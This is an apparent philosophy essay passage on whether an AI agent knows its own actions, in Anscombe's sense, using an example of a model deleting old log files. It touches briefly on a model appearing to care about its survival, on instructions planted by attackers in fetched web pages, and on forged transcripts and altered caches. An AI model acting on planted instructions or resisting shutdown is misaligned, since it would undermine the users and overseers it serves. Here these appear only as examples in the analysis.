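Taken literally, then, §8 implies that a model knows which tokens are in its input without observing them. But it also knows the tokens of the user's request to clear the old log files in this way, and it did not write that request. Taking in a token is therefore like knowing that one's knee is bent, which people can know without observation whether they or a doctor bent it. Teichman notes that when Anscombe extended such knowledge from limbs to intentions, she had to change how one corrects it. A person who is wrong about her knee corrects what she said, and a model that misreports a token has to do the same.

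The result is different for the step from the tokens to the act. A model could conclude "I am deleting files" from the fact that the assistant's turn contains a `find` command that ends in `-delete`. One can describe the command without describing the act, as with the tingle in the knee, so the transcript is a possible criterion for what the model says it is doing.

The model might need the tokens of the command to be present in order to answer, yet not base its answer on them. Anscombe thought the same of the sensations in a person's legs. Under this test, a defender of the reading view has to show that the model uses the command as evidence for its answer.

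### Hearing oneself speak

A speaker hears her own words with the same ears she uses to hear other people, but she doesn't normally find out what she is saying by listening. So the fact that a model's output comes back as input doesn't by itself show that the model learns what it is writing by reading it.

The usual reply is that people have more to go on than hearing. Ortega and colleagues mention an example from the brain. When the motor system sends a signal to move, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then tell the results of the person's own movements from outside events. Neuroscientists call this an efferent copy, and some suspect it explains why people can't tickle themselves. The embedding layer receives only a token and its place in the text, with no such copy.

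A speaker can also finish her sentence with her ears blocked, much as Anscombe could finish hers on the blackboard with her eyes shut. Anscombe took eyesight to be an "aid" for a writer, but a model can't continue without reading its own words. If the software stopped adding the chosen tokens to the text, every pass would start from the same input and compute the same probabilities, so the model would never get past the first token of the delete command.

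But someone who needs feedback can still have a special way of knowing what she is doing. The conductor in Schwenkler's example has to hear the orchestra to go on conducting, but he knows what he is doing in a different way from the audience. The efferent copy also explains less than the reply requires. It carries information about a movement of the lips and tongue, but the speaker knows which claim she is making. A person could have a perfect record of her muscle signals and still not know what her sentence meant.

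People must therefore have some grasp of what they mean to say, besides hearing themselves say it, and a model might have a counterpart to this. There is evidence that one open model settles on a food before writing about it, which is at least a candidate. The reading view thus depends on a claim about what happens inside the network, which the shared channel can't establish.

### The command and the deleted files

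The dispute is about how the model knows which command it wrote. On any account, the model learns from the tool's reply whether the files are gone, since it has no other access to the disk. If the reply is "Permission denied," the files are still there, and a model that had said they were deleted would be wrong no matter how it knew what it had written.

A human administrator also depends on the reply. She is like the painter with the yellow wall, except that she can't see the change directly when the files are on a distant server. She might agree with Anscombe that she knows without observation that she is deleting files, and still need to look at the screen to know that she has finished.

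Some effects are not part of what the agent set out to do. In an example that Schwenkler quotes, Anscombe opens a window, which throws a spot of light on the wall. When someone who can see only the wall asks her about the light, she realizes that it comes from opening the window. Similarly, deleting the logs might set off an alarm in the shop's monitoring software. The model could learn of the alarm only from a later message, and would then have to work out that its own command had caused it.

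The command is complete before any reply arrives, so knowing what it was doesn't depend on the reply. An administrator who has just typed it can say what she told the server to do without looking at her screen. According to the reading view, the model has to read the command back. If the view is wrong about this, the model would know its command without observation and learn from the tool what the command had done, which resembles Donnellan's two-factor account.

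### A character with nobody behind it

The argument so far has assumed that the words belong to the model, but a more radical version of the reading view denies this. In 2022 the writer Janus proposed that a network trained to predict text is a simulator, which can produce any number of characters without being any of them. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, though nobody says that physics made a mistake when she gets an answer wrong.

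Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea for chat systems. The developer's opening text describes a helpful assistant, and the network continues the dialogue as such a character plausibly would. On their account, the network starts with a range of possible characters rather than one fully defined character, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the system has to "think of" an object. At the end, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which it could not do if it had chosen one at the start.

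They add that a system could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. But a model that had to consult such a note would learn what it had "thought of" by reading, as the reading view claims.

On this account, the command in the log-file case would be the act of a character, a competent assistant, and "I'm deleting log files" would be that character's line. The character can know what it is doing the way people in novels do, but nothing in the network knows the act as its own, because the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no-one at home" when a chat system appears to care about its survival.

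The way networks learn to predict text gives this picture some support. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the text already exists. When a prediction doesn't match it, the training procedure changes the network, not the text, just as the detective corrects his record when it is mistaken. Once the network generates text, however, its predictions help determine what the text will be, so there is no finished text for them to match. A novelist doesn't find out what her character does next by watching the character. So even if the act belongs to a character, whatever produces that character need not be observing it. Shanahan and colleagues would answer that a simulator, unlike a novelist, has no aims.

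They have a harder time explaining who deleted the files. A character in a story can delete only the files in the story, and these were on a real server. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about safety, acknowledge that when role-play has real effects, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot." The point also applies to knowledge. If anything knows that it deleted the shop's logs, it must be something outside the story, such as the network or the system around it.

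A later paper, *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), agrees that there is no agent, concluding that a language model does not meet the conditions for autonomous agency. If so, there is no practical knowledge to explain. But practical knowledge may not require autonomy. A clerk who copies whatever his employer hands him hasn't chosen the goal, but he still copies intentionally and knows that he is doing so. *Talking About Large Language Models* denied knowledge to simple chat systems for a different reason, which is that they do not inhabit the world human speakers share. This reason applies less clearly to a system that can receive an error message from a disk and try another command.

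Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models, which have had only pretraining, and allowed that the distinction between simulator and character might break down with further training. That training corrects mistakes differently than pretraining does. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that it usually applies only to the assistant's words, and that it may select them for success at a task or for people's approval instead of their likelihood. If a command deletes the wrong files, the training makes such commands less likely. The mistake was in what the model did, as the shopper's was when he brought home margarine. But such training could produce good commands in a system that has no knowledge of its acts, so the parallel with the shopper is incomplete. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that trained assistants, unlike base models, respond differently to their own text, which they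 describe as a shift from simulation toward "enaction." They did not test long agent sessions, in which the model's own words alternate with large amounts of tool output.

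## The view that a forward pass can hold practical knowledge

On the reading view, the model's knowledge of the delete command comes from the passes that read it back. A rival view is that the model has this knowledge before it writes the command. When the network has read the user's request and is about to write `find`, something in its activations already makes a command that deletes old logs more likely than one that lists them. If that state represents the command and helps produce it, the state might be the model's knowledge of what it is doing. Reading the command back would then be useful for checking it, like a writer's glance at the page, but wouldn't be the source of the knowledge.

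In §48, Anscombe calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands," a phrase she takes from Aquinas. Her readers disagree about what "cause" means here, and the case that a forward pass can hold such knowledge is stronger on some interpretations than on others.

### The architect and the visitor

In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, Schwenkler traces the idea of practical knowledge to Aquinas's account of how God knows the world. Knowing something usually means taking it in, but Aquinas's God can't do this because he depends on nothing outside himself. Aquinas answered that God knows created things through his own ideas of them, because those ideas bring the things into existence. He compared this to an architect's knowledge of a house, which comes before the house and sets the standard for it, while a visitor gets her knowledge from the house. Aquinas thought that human practical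 thinking is related to what it makes in the same way.

Unlike God, an architect needs stone and builders, so she can be wrong about what she is making. In *Intention*, a man working a pump believes that he is filling a house's water tank, but the water is escaping through a hole in the pipe. Schwenkler adds a variant in which the man is working the pump of the wrong house. The log-file agent could fail in the first way if the server denied permission, and in the second if the model named the wrong folder. Even before anything reaches the disk, the network depends on code outside it to draw each token.

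For Aquinas, knowledge is fully practical only if the knower can produce the thing known, considers how to produce it, and does so in order to produce it. A builder who works out how to build a house purely out of interest lacks that purpose. A network that writes the same `find` line for a tutorial as it would to clear a real server is in a similar position, and its activations may be much the same in both cases. Anyone looking for practical knowledge in the activations therefore has to find something that differs between doing the job and explaining it.

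### Bringing an action about and making it what it is

An efficient cause brings something about, as the blow of an axe makes a tree fall. Thomas Hobbes explained action this way, as the result of small motions inside the body that grow into walking and speaking. A formal cause makes a thing what it is. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti is moving her hand to crack an egg, and cracking the egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone making an omelette could move in exactly the same way, but Vashti is making a soufflé because of how she understands what her movements are for. Anscombe compared this to writing, where chalk marks form a sentence only because they mean something.

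On the formalist reading of §48, an agent's knowledge is the formal cause of her action, because it orders what she does into means and ends. Anscombe gave this reading some support in 1983, when she denied that carrying out an intention is a causal relation between the intention and the act.

But a formal cause might make no difference to what happens. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Schwenkler points out that the leaves could think of their path as a route to somewhere and be right about every turn, yet still follow the same path if they had no such thoughts. He therefore adds two conditions from Aquinas. What the agent knows must be within her power, and her knowledge must aim at producing it. Two men might each pick up a packet of margarine and judge "this is butter." When the one who means to buy butter discovers the mistake,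 he will put the packet back. The one who only wanted to see what the packet was will change his judgment instead. Only the first man used the judgment to control what he was doing. *Practical Knowledge*, a book chapter on §§44–48, similarly argues that Anscombe meant an agent's knowledge to be both the formal and the efficient cause of the action.

Normativists start from Aristotle's thesis that an action is the conclusion of practical reasoning. Eric Marcus, in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, takes this to mean that the action *is* a judgment about what to do, so whatever explains how an agent knows her judgment also explains how she knows her action. Someone building a Lego penguin can tell his sister on the phone what he is doing without looking at the model, though he couldn't build it without looking. Marcus distinguishes knowing what one is up to from knowing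 that one is "actually" doing it. The second is a judgment that the plan is working, which a bystander could also make. Marcus denies that there is any gap between the action and what the agent knows in acting, though a critic may suspect that "what I am up to" is only what I intend, which would bring back the two-factor account.

Other readers treat skill as central because neither ordering one's movements nor judging what to do explains how knowledge can *produce* anything. Marcus himself appeals to skill in answering the objection that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. He says that an agent's knowledge is no accident because she could not easily have failed. Skill is the easiest requirement for a network to meet, at least in part. A model that reliably writes correct `find` commands has an ability it acquired in training, but a pocket calculator that reliably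 adds also has an ability. So on this reading, too, the network has to know what it is doing as well as do it well.

### Three states that might qualify

The most obvious candidate is the set of probabilities for the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that researchers who train models by rewarding their outputs call the model a "policy," meaning something that assigns a probability to each possible action. The actions are the tokens of the vocabulary. Suppose that after `-mtime +30` the network gives `-delete` a probability of 0.97 and `-print`, which would only list the files, a probability of 0.02. (For simplicity, count each option as one token.)

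These probabilities pass the evidence test, since the network computes them before the token exists, but they do poorly on the other tests. If the software draws `-print`, it has made neither the shopper's kind of mistake nor the detective's, because an event with a probability of 2 percent sometimes happens. Assigning `-delete` a probability of 0.97 also doesn't amount to knowing that one is writing `-delete`. Even a probability of 1 would be about a single token, so it could at most be knowledge of writing that token, not of deleting logs or freeing up space.

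A representation of a later word or topic could cover more. While the network is writing `find`, its activations might already represent deletion, and this might make `-delete` more likely later in the command. The network can't have formed this representation by reading `-delete`, which hasn't been written yet, but it might have inferred it from the user's request to clear old files. A bystander who had read the request could also predict a delete command. The representation differs from the bystander's prediction only if it helps to produce the word, which experimenters can test by altering the representation and seeing whether the text changes.

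Even then, the state might represent a word rather than an act. A poet who has settled on "night" as her next rhyme knows which word is coming but need not be thinking about the night. Anscombe also distinguished intentions from mental causes, so a state may lead to an action without being the intention behind it. For example, a tune in a writer's head may make her choose a word without her meaning anything by the choice. To pass the description test for "deleting old logs," the network's state would have to represent the deletion as something to do.

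The key-value cache is a longer-lasting candidate. The user never mentioned thirty days, so the model chose that figure. Suppose the entries stored at the user's last words already encoded this choice, much as Asvin G. and Lindsey report that such entries can encode a choice of food. A later pass could then use those entries to answer "What are you doing?" without taking the figure from the command.

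Later passes can't revise an entry at an earlier position, so the stored choice resembles a shopping list, which stays the same whatever ends up in the basket. That suits the error test, provided that later passes correct the output when it departs from the choice. But by itself the stored choice fails the fact test, because the network computed it before the command existed. Matthias Haase's objection to normativism, which Marcus discusses, shows that the missing part is knowledge of what the agent has already done. A man who knows that the spatula is in the drawer because he put it there doesn't remember *someone* putting it there and then work out that it was him. Similarly, a model halfway through its command needs to know that it has written `-mtime +30` and has not yet written `-delete`. It gets this from the tokens and the entries stored at their positions, and a forged text would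 reproduce both.

The candidates also differ in which readings of "cause" they could satisfy.

| State | Efficient cause | Formal cause | Judgment about what to do | Exercise of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Yes, together with the random draw | No, because they cover one token | Only where one token decides the matter | Yes, but only in choosing a token |
| Later word or topic | Yes, if altering it alters the text | Possibly, if earlier tokens serve it as means | Possibly, if it represents an act | Yes, if it helps the command succeed |
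| State at earlier positions | Yes, if later passes draw on it | Possibly, since it can cover the whole command | Possibly, since it can record a settled choice | Only together with the passes that use it |

The formal sense is the hardest to test. The option `-mtime +30` is meant to protect recent logs. If a state in the network orders the command into means and ends, then changing that state to represent "delete everything" should remove the option from the command. One might object that the command deletes the same files whatever any activation represents. A formalist can reply that Vashti's egg would also break whatever she thought she was making, and that her understanding determines only whether breaking it is part of making a soufflé.

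### Expectations that make themselves true

David Velleman's theory of intention seems to suit a predictor whose predictions become its output. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an intention on this theory as a belief, specifically an expectation that makes itself true, arises from a desire for it to come true, and represents itself as such an expectation. For example, a person walks home because she expects to. Velleman, in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains that an agent mainly wants to know what he is doing at the moment, and usually gets this knowledge by knowing what he is about to do.

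When a network generates text, it makes a delete command likely by predicting one. If Velleman is right that intentions are expectations, the fact that a network only predicts is no reason to deny that it can intend.

The definition is stricter than this comparison suggests. Holton describes an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep, stays awake because of the belief, and realizes that the belief is keeping him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, since the belief didn't come from a wish to do so. A network with only pretraining seems to be in the same position. Further training might supply a counterpart to the wish by making the network expect commands that succeed, but perhaps only the people who chose the reward want them to succeed.

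Velleman also requires the expectation to represent itself as self-fulfilling. A network can compute probabilities for the user's next words in the same way as for its own, but only its expectations about its own words help to make themselves true. To meet this condition, it would have to treat the two differently *because* its own words depend on what it expects. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that trained assistants do respond differently to their own text, but a model could recognize its words without representing its expectations as their cause.

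Holton also reports two worries of Rae Langton's. One is whether anybody can form a belief merely because it will make itself true. If a card in a closed box has whatever color a person believes it to have, she has no basis for believing it is one color rather than another. A language model would have no trouble here. If the network gives red, blue and green a probability of one third each, the software draws one, and later passes continue with that color. But this counts against the comparison with Velleman, because the draw settled the color and the network hadn't expected that color more than the others.

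Langton's other worry is that such beliefs have the wrong direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to follow the facts. Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom suggests a reply. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains that a person can be in a position to affirm any of several incompatible predictions about what she will do, because whichever she affirms will be correct. She doesn't ignore the facts by choosing one, since they don't yet favor any. The critic can answer that she still makes the prediction without support, because it has support only once she has made it. Being correct is not enough, because if the software draws tokens according to a network's probabilities, those probabilities are accurate by construction, even if the network writes nonsense.

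Many philosophers deny that intentions are beliefs. According to Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul hold that a person can intend to do something without believing that she will. Clark argues that intending always comes with such a belief, but that the belief is not part of the intention. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that practical knowledge involves intention the way ordinary knowledge involves belief. On either Clark's or Campbell's view, the next-token probabilities are the wrong place to look for an intention, and it would be better to look for a state that settles what to write, from which the probabilities follow.

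### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a state that represents 20 degrees and, through the boiler, brings the room to that temperature. Few people would say the thermostat knows what it is doing. So a state can cause what it represents without being knowledge, and the activations that lead to the delete command might be states of this kind.

The thermostat's setting does surprisingly well on Anscombe's tests. It doesn't come from measuring the room, so it passes the evidence test. When the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat heats the room rather than changing the setting, so it corrects the mismatch in the same direction as the shopper. It also has the power that the leaves lacked. Schwenkler can answer that he was explaining what makes a *thought* practical, and that a thermostat has no thoughts. But he leaves open whether the aim of practical knowledge can be defined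 entirely by what a thing is disposed to do. If so, it is hard to see what would exclude the thermostat. If not, evidence about what a network's states cause would never be enough to show that it has practical knowledge.

The fact test separates the thermostat from Vashti more clearly. The setting would still be 20 if the boiler broke, so it carries no information about whether the room is warm. The thermometer does carry that information, but it records the room's temperature as the detective's list records what is in the basket. Vashti's knowledge that she is making a soufflé guides her next step, and she expresses the same knowledge when someone asks what she is doing. More elaborate machinery doesn't remove this difference. A control system for a large building might choose between boilers, vents and blinds, and still keep its target in one component and its measurements in another.

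This comparison suggests checking, in the log-file case, whether the state that led the model to write `-mtime +30` also leads it to answer that it is deleting files older than thirty days. If so, one state both guides the command and informs the report. If the model instead takes the figure from the text of the command, one state guides the command and another informs the report, like a setting and a separate thermometer.

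Finding a single state with both roles would be significant but not decisive. An engineer could wire a thermostat's display to its setting so that it showed "heating to 20," but the display couldn't answer the question "Why?" The agent can reply that it is deleting the files to free up disk space, and if the server refuses the command, it can try another way to free space. These abilities don't prove that the agent has knowledge, since a program might have both without understanding anything, but they are closer to what Anscombe described than a state merely causing what it represents.

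### Correcting the prediction or the deed

Pretraining adjusts the network to match the text, so it has the detective's direction of fit. This supports the objection to all three candidates that if the activations are parts of a device for predicting what people have written, they hold only speculative knowledge, even when software uses the predictions to write something new.

How a state arose doesn't determine how a system uses it, though. A man could find the detective's list of last week's purchases and use it to buy the same things again. The list would still be an accurate record, but it would now also serve as an instruction. If he came home with margarine instead of butter, the mistake would be in what he bought. So the objection shows that pretraining doesn't give predictions a practical role, but they might acquire one afterwards.

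Training on rewarded outputs is the obvious way for a forward pass to acquire practical knowledge. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback become worse at predicting arbitrary documents. They suggest that these models rely on "implicit blueprints," stretches of text that recur across a model's answers to the same prompt and around which it builds the rest of each answer. A detective who started shopping for himself and stopped watching other shoppers would probably also get worse at predicting what they buy. But a change in what a model predicts well doesn't show that it corrects its output to match a plan, and the repeated phrases could be a habit.

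A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that rewards reverse the direction of fit. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyzes STaR, a method in which a model produces answers and trains on the ones that earn a reward. The task is to multiply a row of numbers, each 1 or −1. The model has already learned from a mixture of long answers, which work through the steps, and short ones, which give only the result. In the first round of STaR, the quantity that training minimizes equals an ordinary next-token prediction error on the same kind of mixture, but with a different share of long answers.

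A simple calculation shows how the share changes. Let $p$ be the share of long answers before the round, and suppose that long answers are always right while short ones are guesses that are right half the time. If only right answers earn the reward, the share of long answers among those that remain is

$$q_1 = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If long answers made up 10 percent of all answers before the round, they make up about 18 percent of the rewarded ones. The network then learns to predict the rewarded answers the same way it learned to predict the original text. In the shopping comparison, the detective still corrects his list to match the purchases, but someone has removed the unsuccessful trips from his evidence.

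This result concerns the first round of one method on an artificial task. Other methods go beyond copying a selected text by also making unsuccessful outputs less likely. *RLP* (2025) combines both kinds of training in one network. The network writes a thought, uses it to predict the next token of an existing text, and is rewarded according to how much information the thought adds. The network produces the thought itself, but its prediction has to match what someone else wrote. So the two directions of fit can occur in the same parameters, and the kind of training isn't enough to tell which one a given activation has.

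Training on rewards treats a bad command as the mistake, just as the margarine is the mistake when the shopper's list says butter, but the standard belongs to whoever set the reward. An employer with a list in mind may scold an assistant for bringing margarine, though the assistant may never have seen the list. The scolding may teach him to bring butter without giving him a list of his own to check the basket against. For the model itself to have the shopper's direction of fit, it would have to notice that its output departs from what it set out to do, and correct the output.

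Whether this happens depends on what the network does during a single run, while its parameters are fixed. Suppose the software draws `-print` although the network strongly favored `-delete`. The network can't take the token back, but it could finish the harmless listing and then issue a second command that deletes the files, as the shopper returns the margarine and picks up butter. Or it could carry on as if the task had always been to list the files, as the detective adjusts his record.

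*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a correction of the shopper's kind, although it concerns a plan and not a finished act. The researchers trained a model to predict how its computer environment would respond, and examined its written reasoning on a task in which a mail server, Postfix, was rejecting messages to certain recipients. After the training, the model predicted that changing the routing settings alone would fail, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing, so it edited the settings for known recipients instead. Before the training, it had made a wrong prediction about the same error. Across tasks of this type, the accuracy of such predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

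Both directions of fit appear in this example. The prediction about Postfix had to match how Postfix behaves, and would have needed correcting if it didn't. The goal of delivering the mail stayed fixed, and the model changed its plan to suit it. But the model did this in written reasoning that took many forward passes, and each pass could use the text produced by earlier ones.

A single pass ends before the software draws the token, so it can't correct its own output and can meet the error test only through what later passes do. The same is true of people over short enough periods, since a tenth of a second of Vashti's brain activity wouldn't show whether she was making a soufflé or an omelette. A state in one pass might still be part of the model's practical knowledge if later passes use it to keep the command on course. In the Postfix example, they could do so at least partly by reading.

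## Whether the context window is part of the agent or a record it consults

The model that worked on the Postfix mail server kept to its goal over many forward passes, and much of what linked those passes was text. On the reading view, the text is each pass's source of information about what the earlier passes did. On another view, the agent includes both the network and its context window. The earlier tokens are then already part of the agent when the next pass processes them, and processing them is how the agent continues what it is doing. Similarly, a person halfway through a sentence keeps track of how it began, and few people would say that she observes the beginning.

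The network's parameters alone are a poor candidate for the agent. They are the same for every customer, and they do nothing until software runs them on text. The log-file job exists only when the network processes this request and this command. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that an ability missing from a bare model may arise in a larger system that contains it. It treats the context window as working memory, and says the files and logs that a harness stores for later are like a notebook.

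### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the notebook example in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers hold that both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they retrieved the address, because the stored information guides their actions in the same way. If Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even with everything inside his head the same.

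Clark and Chalmers propose a rule of thumb that Clark calls the Parity Principle in *Memento's Revenge*. Under this rule, a process outside the head is cognitive if people would readily call it cognitive if it happened inside the head.

One objection is that Otto, unlike Inga, has to look at a page. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes the notebook is outside the system. If Otto and his notebook form a single system, the flow of information between them "is not perceptual at all." By the same reasoning, the log-file agent does not observe its delete command, because nothing has reached the agent from outside.

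Clark also answers an objection that closely resembles the reading view. According to the objection, Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he looks. Clark replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory contains the address, and that the extra step is just as unnecessary for Otto, who uses the notebook without thinking about it. The reading view gives the model a similar extra step, in which it first registers that the assistant's turn contains a delete command and then concludes that it is deleting files. Clark can leave the step out of Otto's case because the explanation is simpler without it, but researchers could test for it in a network by looking for a state that represents the command as something in the transcript and checking whether the model's answer depends on that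 state.

### Constant use, easy access and trust

Clark and Chalmers name three features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he finds.

The context window has the first feature more fully than the notebook does, because Otto can shower without his notebook but a network can't compute a next token without any text. Clark and Chalmers take seriously the worry that outside aids are too easy to detach, which suggests that the real mind is the portable core that remains. This worry applies less to a network than to Otto, who is still himself without his notebook, because a network without its window has no activity to continue.

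A network that receives every position may still not use some of them. *The Library Theorem* (2026), which concerns models that look things up in an indexed store of files, describes the model and store together as "a different cognitive system," but only while the model consults the store. A model that ignores the index and answers from what it learned in training is working alone. Likewise, if the log-file agent said "thirty days" only because that is a common setting, the command would be in its window but would play no part in the answer.

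The model can easily access the context window, since attention reaches it within the forward pass. For stores outside the window, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) treats speed as the deciding factor. A lookup takes about 100 microseconds in a store inside the agent's own process and about 110 milliseconds in one elsewhere on a network. The slower lookup interrupts the agent's reasoning, so the agent consults that store as a service, while the faster store is eligible to be its working memory. Clark and Chalmers set a looser standard. They imagine Lucy, whose memory is unusually poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and hold that she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street. So a log of last week's session that the model has to open with a command might be part of the agent by their standard but not by that of *Memory in the Loop*.

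A model relies on some parts of its context window more readily than others. Models usually carry on from their own earlier words without comment, as they did when Cetoli swapped some of them. But a web page fetched by a tool may contain errors or instructions planted by an attacker, so a careful model evaluates the page before acting on it. Clark denies that looking things up on Google extends a person's mind, because the person doesn't automatically accept the results. By that standard, the model's own turns can be part of the agent even though tool output in the same window is not.

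Clark and Chalmers mention a fourth feature, though they doubt that it is necessary. Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some point, and the entry is in the notebook because he did. Even if the endorsement need not be conscious, this condition would exclude a prefill, which can meet the other three. It might also exclude some of the model's real output, such as an unlikely `-print` that the software happened to draw.

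### Remembering and acting

Clark and Chalmers wrote about beliefs such as where a museum is. If the museum has moved, Inga's memory and Otto's notebook both need correcting, so both people have speculative knowledge. Even if a defender of the extended view shows that the model meets all the conditions, this would establish only that the model *remembers* its command. That would answer the objection that it learns of the command by observation, which matters for the evidence test, but remembering what one did is different from the knowledge one has in doing it.

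To pass the error test, the agent needs something in the window that its later output has to match, and written reasoning can serve. Suppose the agent wrote "remove only logs older than thirty days" before it started, left out the age limit when drafting the command for the second folder, noticed, and restored it. It would have used the sentence as the shopper uses his list. It might use the first command, which has already run, to report what happened, as the detective uses his list. The sentence and the command are both ordinary text in the same window, so whether either is a plan or a record depends on how later passes use it. The extended view explains how such a plan can belong to the agent, but not why the agent corrects its output to match it.

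### What happens when the cache is deleted

If the servers discard the key-value cache after the first command, they can rebuild it, apart from rounding, from the parameters $\theta$ and the tokens $x$:

$$C = f_\theta(x)$$

The model's answer depends on its past only through this cache and the tokens, so

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{how } x \text{ came about}) = P_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

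Given the same text, the model processes `-delete` the same way whether the software sampled it from the network's own probabilities or someone typed it. Defenders of the reading view conclude that the text determines everything the model can know about its past, and that the model is therefore in the position of a reader.

The reply begins with the fact that the right-hand side depends on $\theta$, so a different network would compute different keys and values from the same text. If one model settles on a food as it reads "Think of a food," another might settle on a different food or on none. On this view, the transcript is less like a neutral record than like notes in a private shorthand that only their writer can fully use.

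An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey gives this some support. Five trained assistants answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. The researchers measured entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one next token and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with around 2 billion. So a trained network does have a special relation to text it wrote. But lower entropy doesn't show that the network recovers its reasons for writing the text, and a novelist might also find his own style the easiest to predict.

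The special relation also depends on the parameters, not on having written the transcript. If a company runs a second copy of the network on the transcript, the copy recovers every state that the cache held, although it wrote nothing. The reading view implies that the second copy learns what another one did. On the extended view, there is one agent throughout, and it has moved to another machine. The extended view fits ordinary practice better here, since an agent such as Codex can continue after its cache is gone, and people don't regard it as a different agent.

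The step from "the text fixes what the model can know" to "the model learns it by reading" is also doubtful. The present state of a person's brain fixes what she can remember about her morning, and an exact copy of that brain would seem to remember a morning it never had. Yet nobody concludes that people learn about their mornings by reading their brains. The cache argument shows only that the model has no trace of having acted that would survive a change to the text. Even this holds only when nobody interferes with the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered a model's cache without changing the words, and the model could sometimes detect the change. Rebuilding the cache from the words would have erased the alteration.

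### Being connected and being a part

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy," the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind from its connection to one. Nerve cells that lead into a muscle are connected to the muscle without being part of it. Similarly, the context window could be indispensable to the network and still be a record that the network consults.

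In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either. He asks whether a thing belongs to a system that thinks, not whether it could think on its own. That answers the joke, but it leaves open which connections are enough to make something part of such a system. Adams and Aizawa propose that a process is cognitive only if it involves content that does not derive from convention. Unlike written words, brain states don't get their meaning from people agreeing on it.

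The tokens in the window are English words and Unix commands, so their content is conventional. Clark addresses conventional content by imagining Martians whose brains store images of text they have seen, so that they can interpret the words later. He thinks people would readily count the images as part of the Martians' memory, even though they consist of conventional writing.

The cache is a harder case for Adams and Aizawa, because nobody agreed that a certain list of numbers should stand for deletion. They might object that the network acquired its states from human writing, and so from human conventions. But they reject a parallel argument about people. A person can picture two sets as overlapping circles only because somebody invented that way of drawing them. Adams and Aizawa say this is a fact about the mental image's history and does not make its content conventional.

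But they also require cognition to consist of particular kinds of causal process. They argue that computers, DVD players and other devices process information differently from brains. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as the claim that these devices cannot process language or recognize faces in varied conditions. They could still point to other differences between brains and networks and conclude that nothing in the system is cognitive.

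This possibility exposes the main weakness in the comparison with Otto. Everyone agrees that Otto is a thinker, whether or not his notebook is part of his mind. With a language model, people dispute whether there is a thinker at all, so the text can't become part of a mind just by being connected to the network. Anyone who holds the extended view has to claim that the network and the text together make up an agent, even if neither would be one alone.

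In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher suggest what such a claim would require. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind is a fallacy, but they hold that cognition spreads across a connected system only if the whole system takes responsibility for a certain kind of meaningful activity. The log-file agent might do something like this if it learned that its command had matched the wrong files, treated the mistake as its own and restored the files. But it might do the same after a forged command, and it would then be taking responsibility for something it had not done.

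Keith Butler, whose criticism Clark discusses, proposed a simpler boundary. He argued that only the brain belongs to the mind, because it controls what a person does in a way that a notebook does not. This gives an odd result for language models, because code outside the network makes the final choice of every token. Clark replies that if only the part that makes the final choice counted, much of the brain would also be outside the mind, including a person's long-term memories.

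### Several authors in one window

If the whole window is part of the agent, a user who types a request is typing directly into the agent's mind. Inga's case makes this less absurd than it sounds. A friend told her about the exhibition, and that news is now part of her memory even though it came from someone else. In the same way, the user's request can be in the agent's working memory as something the agent has been told.

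The reply leaves a problem, because Inga remembers both what she has done and what she has heard, and having both in memory isn't enough for her to know which is which. If the agent includes the whole window, the model's command and the user's request are both part of it. To know that the command was its own act, the model needs something further, such as the role marker or some recognition of its own text. The extended view doesn't explain how either works, so on this point it relies on the same cues as the reading view.

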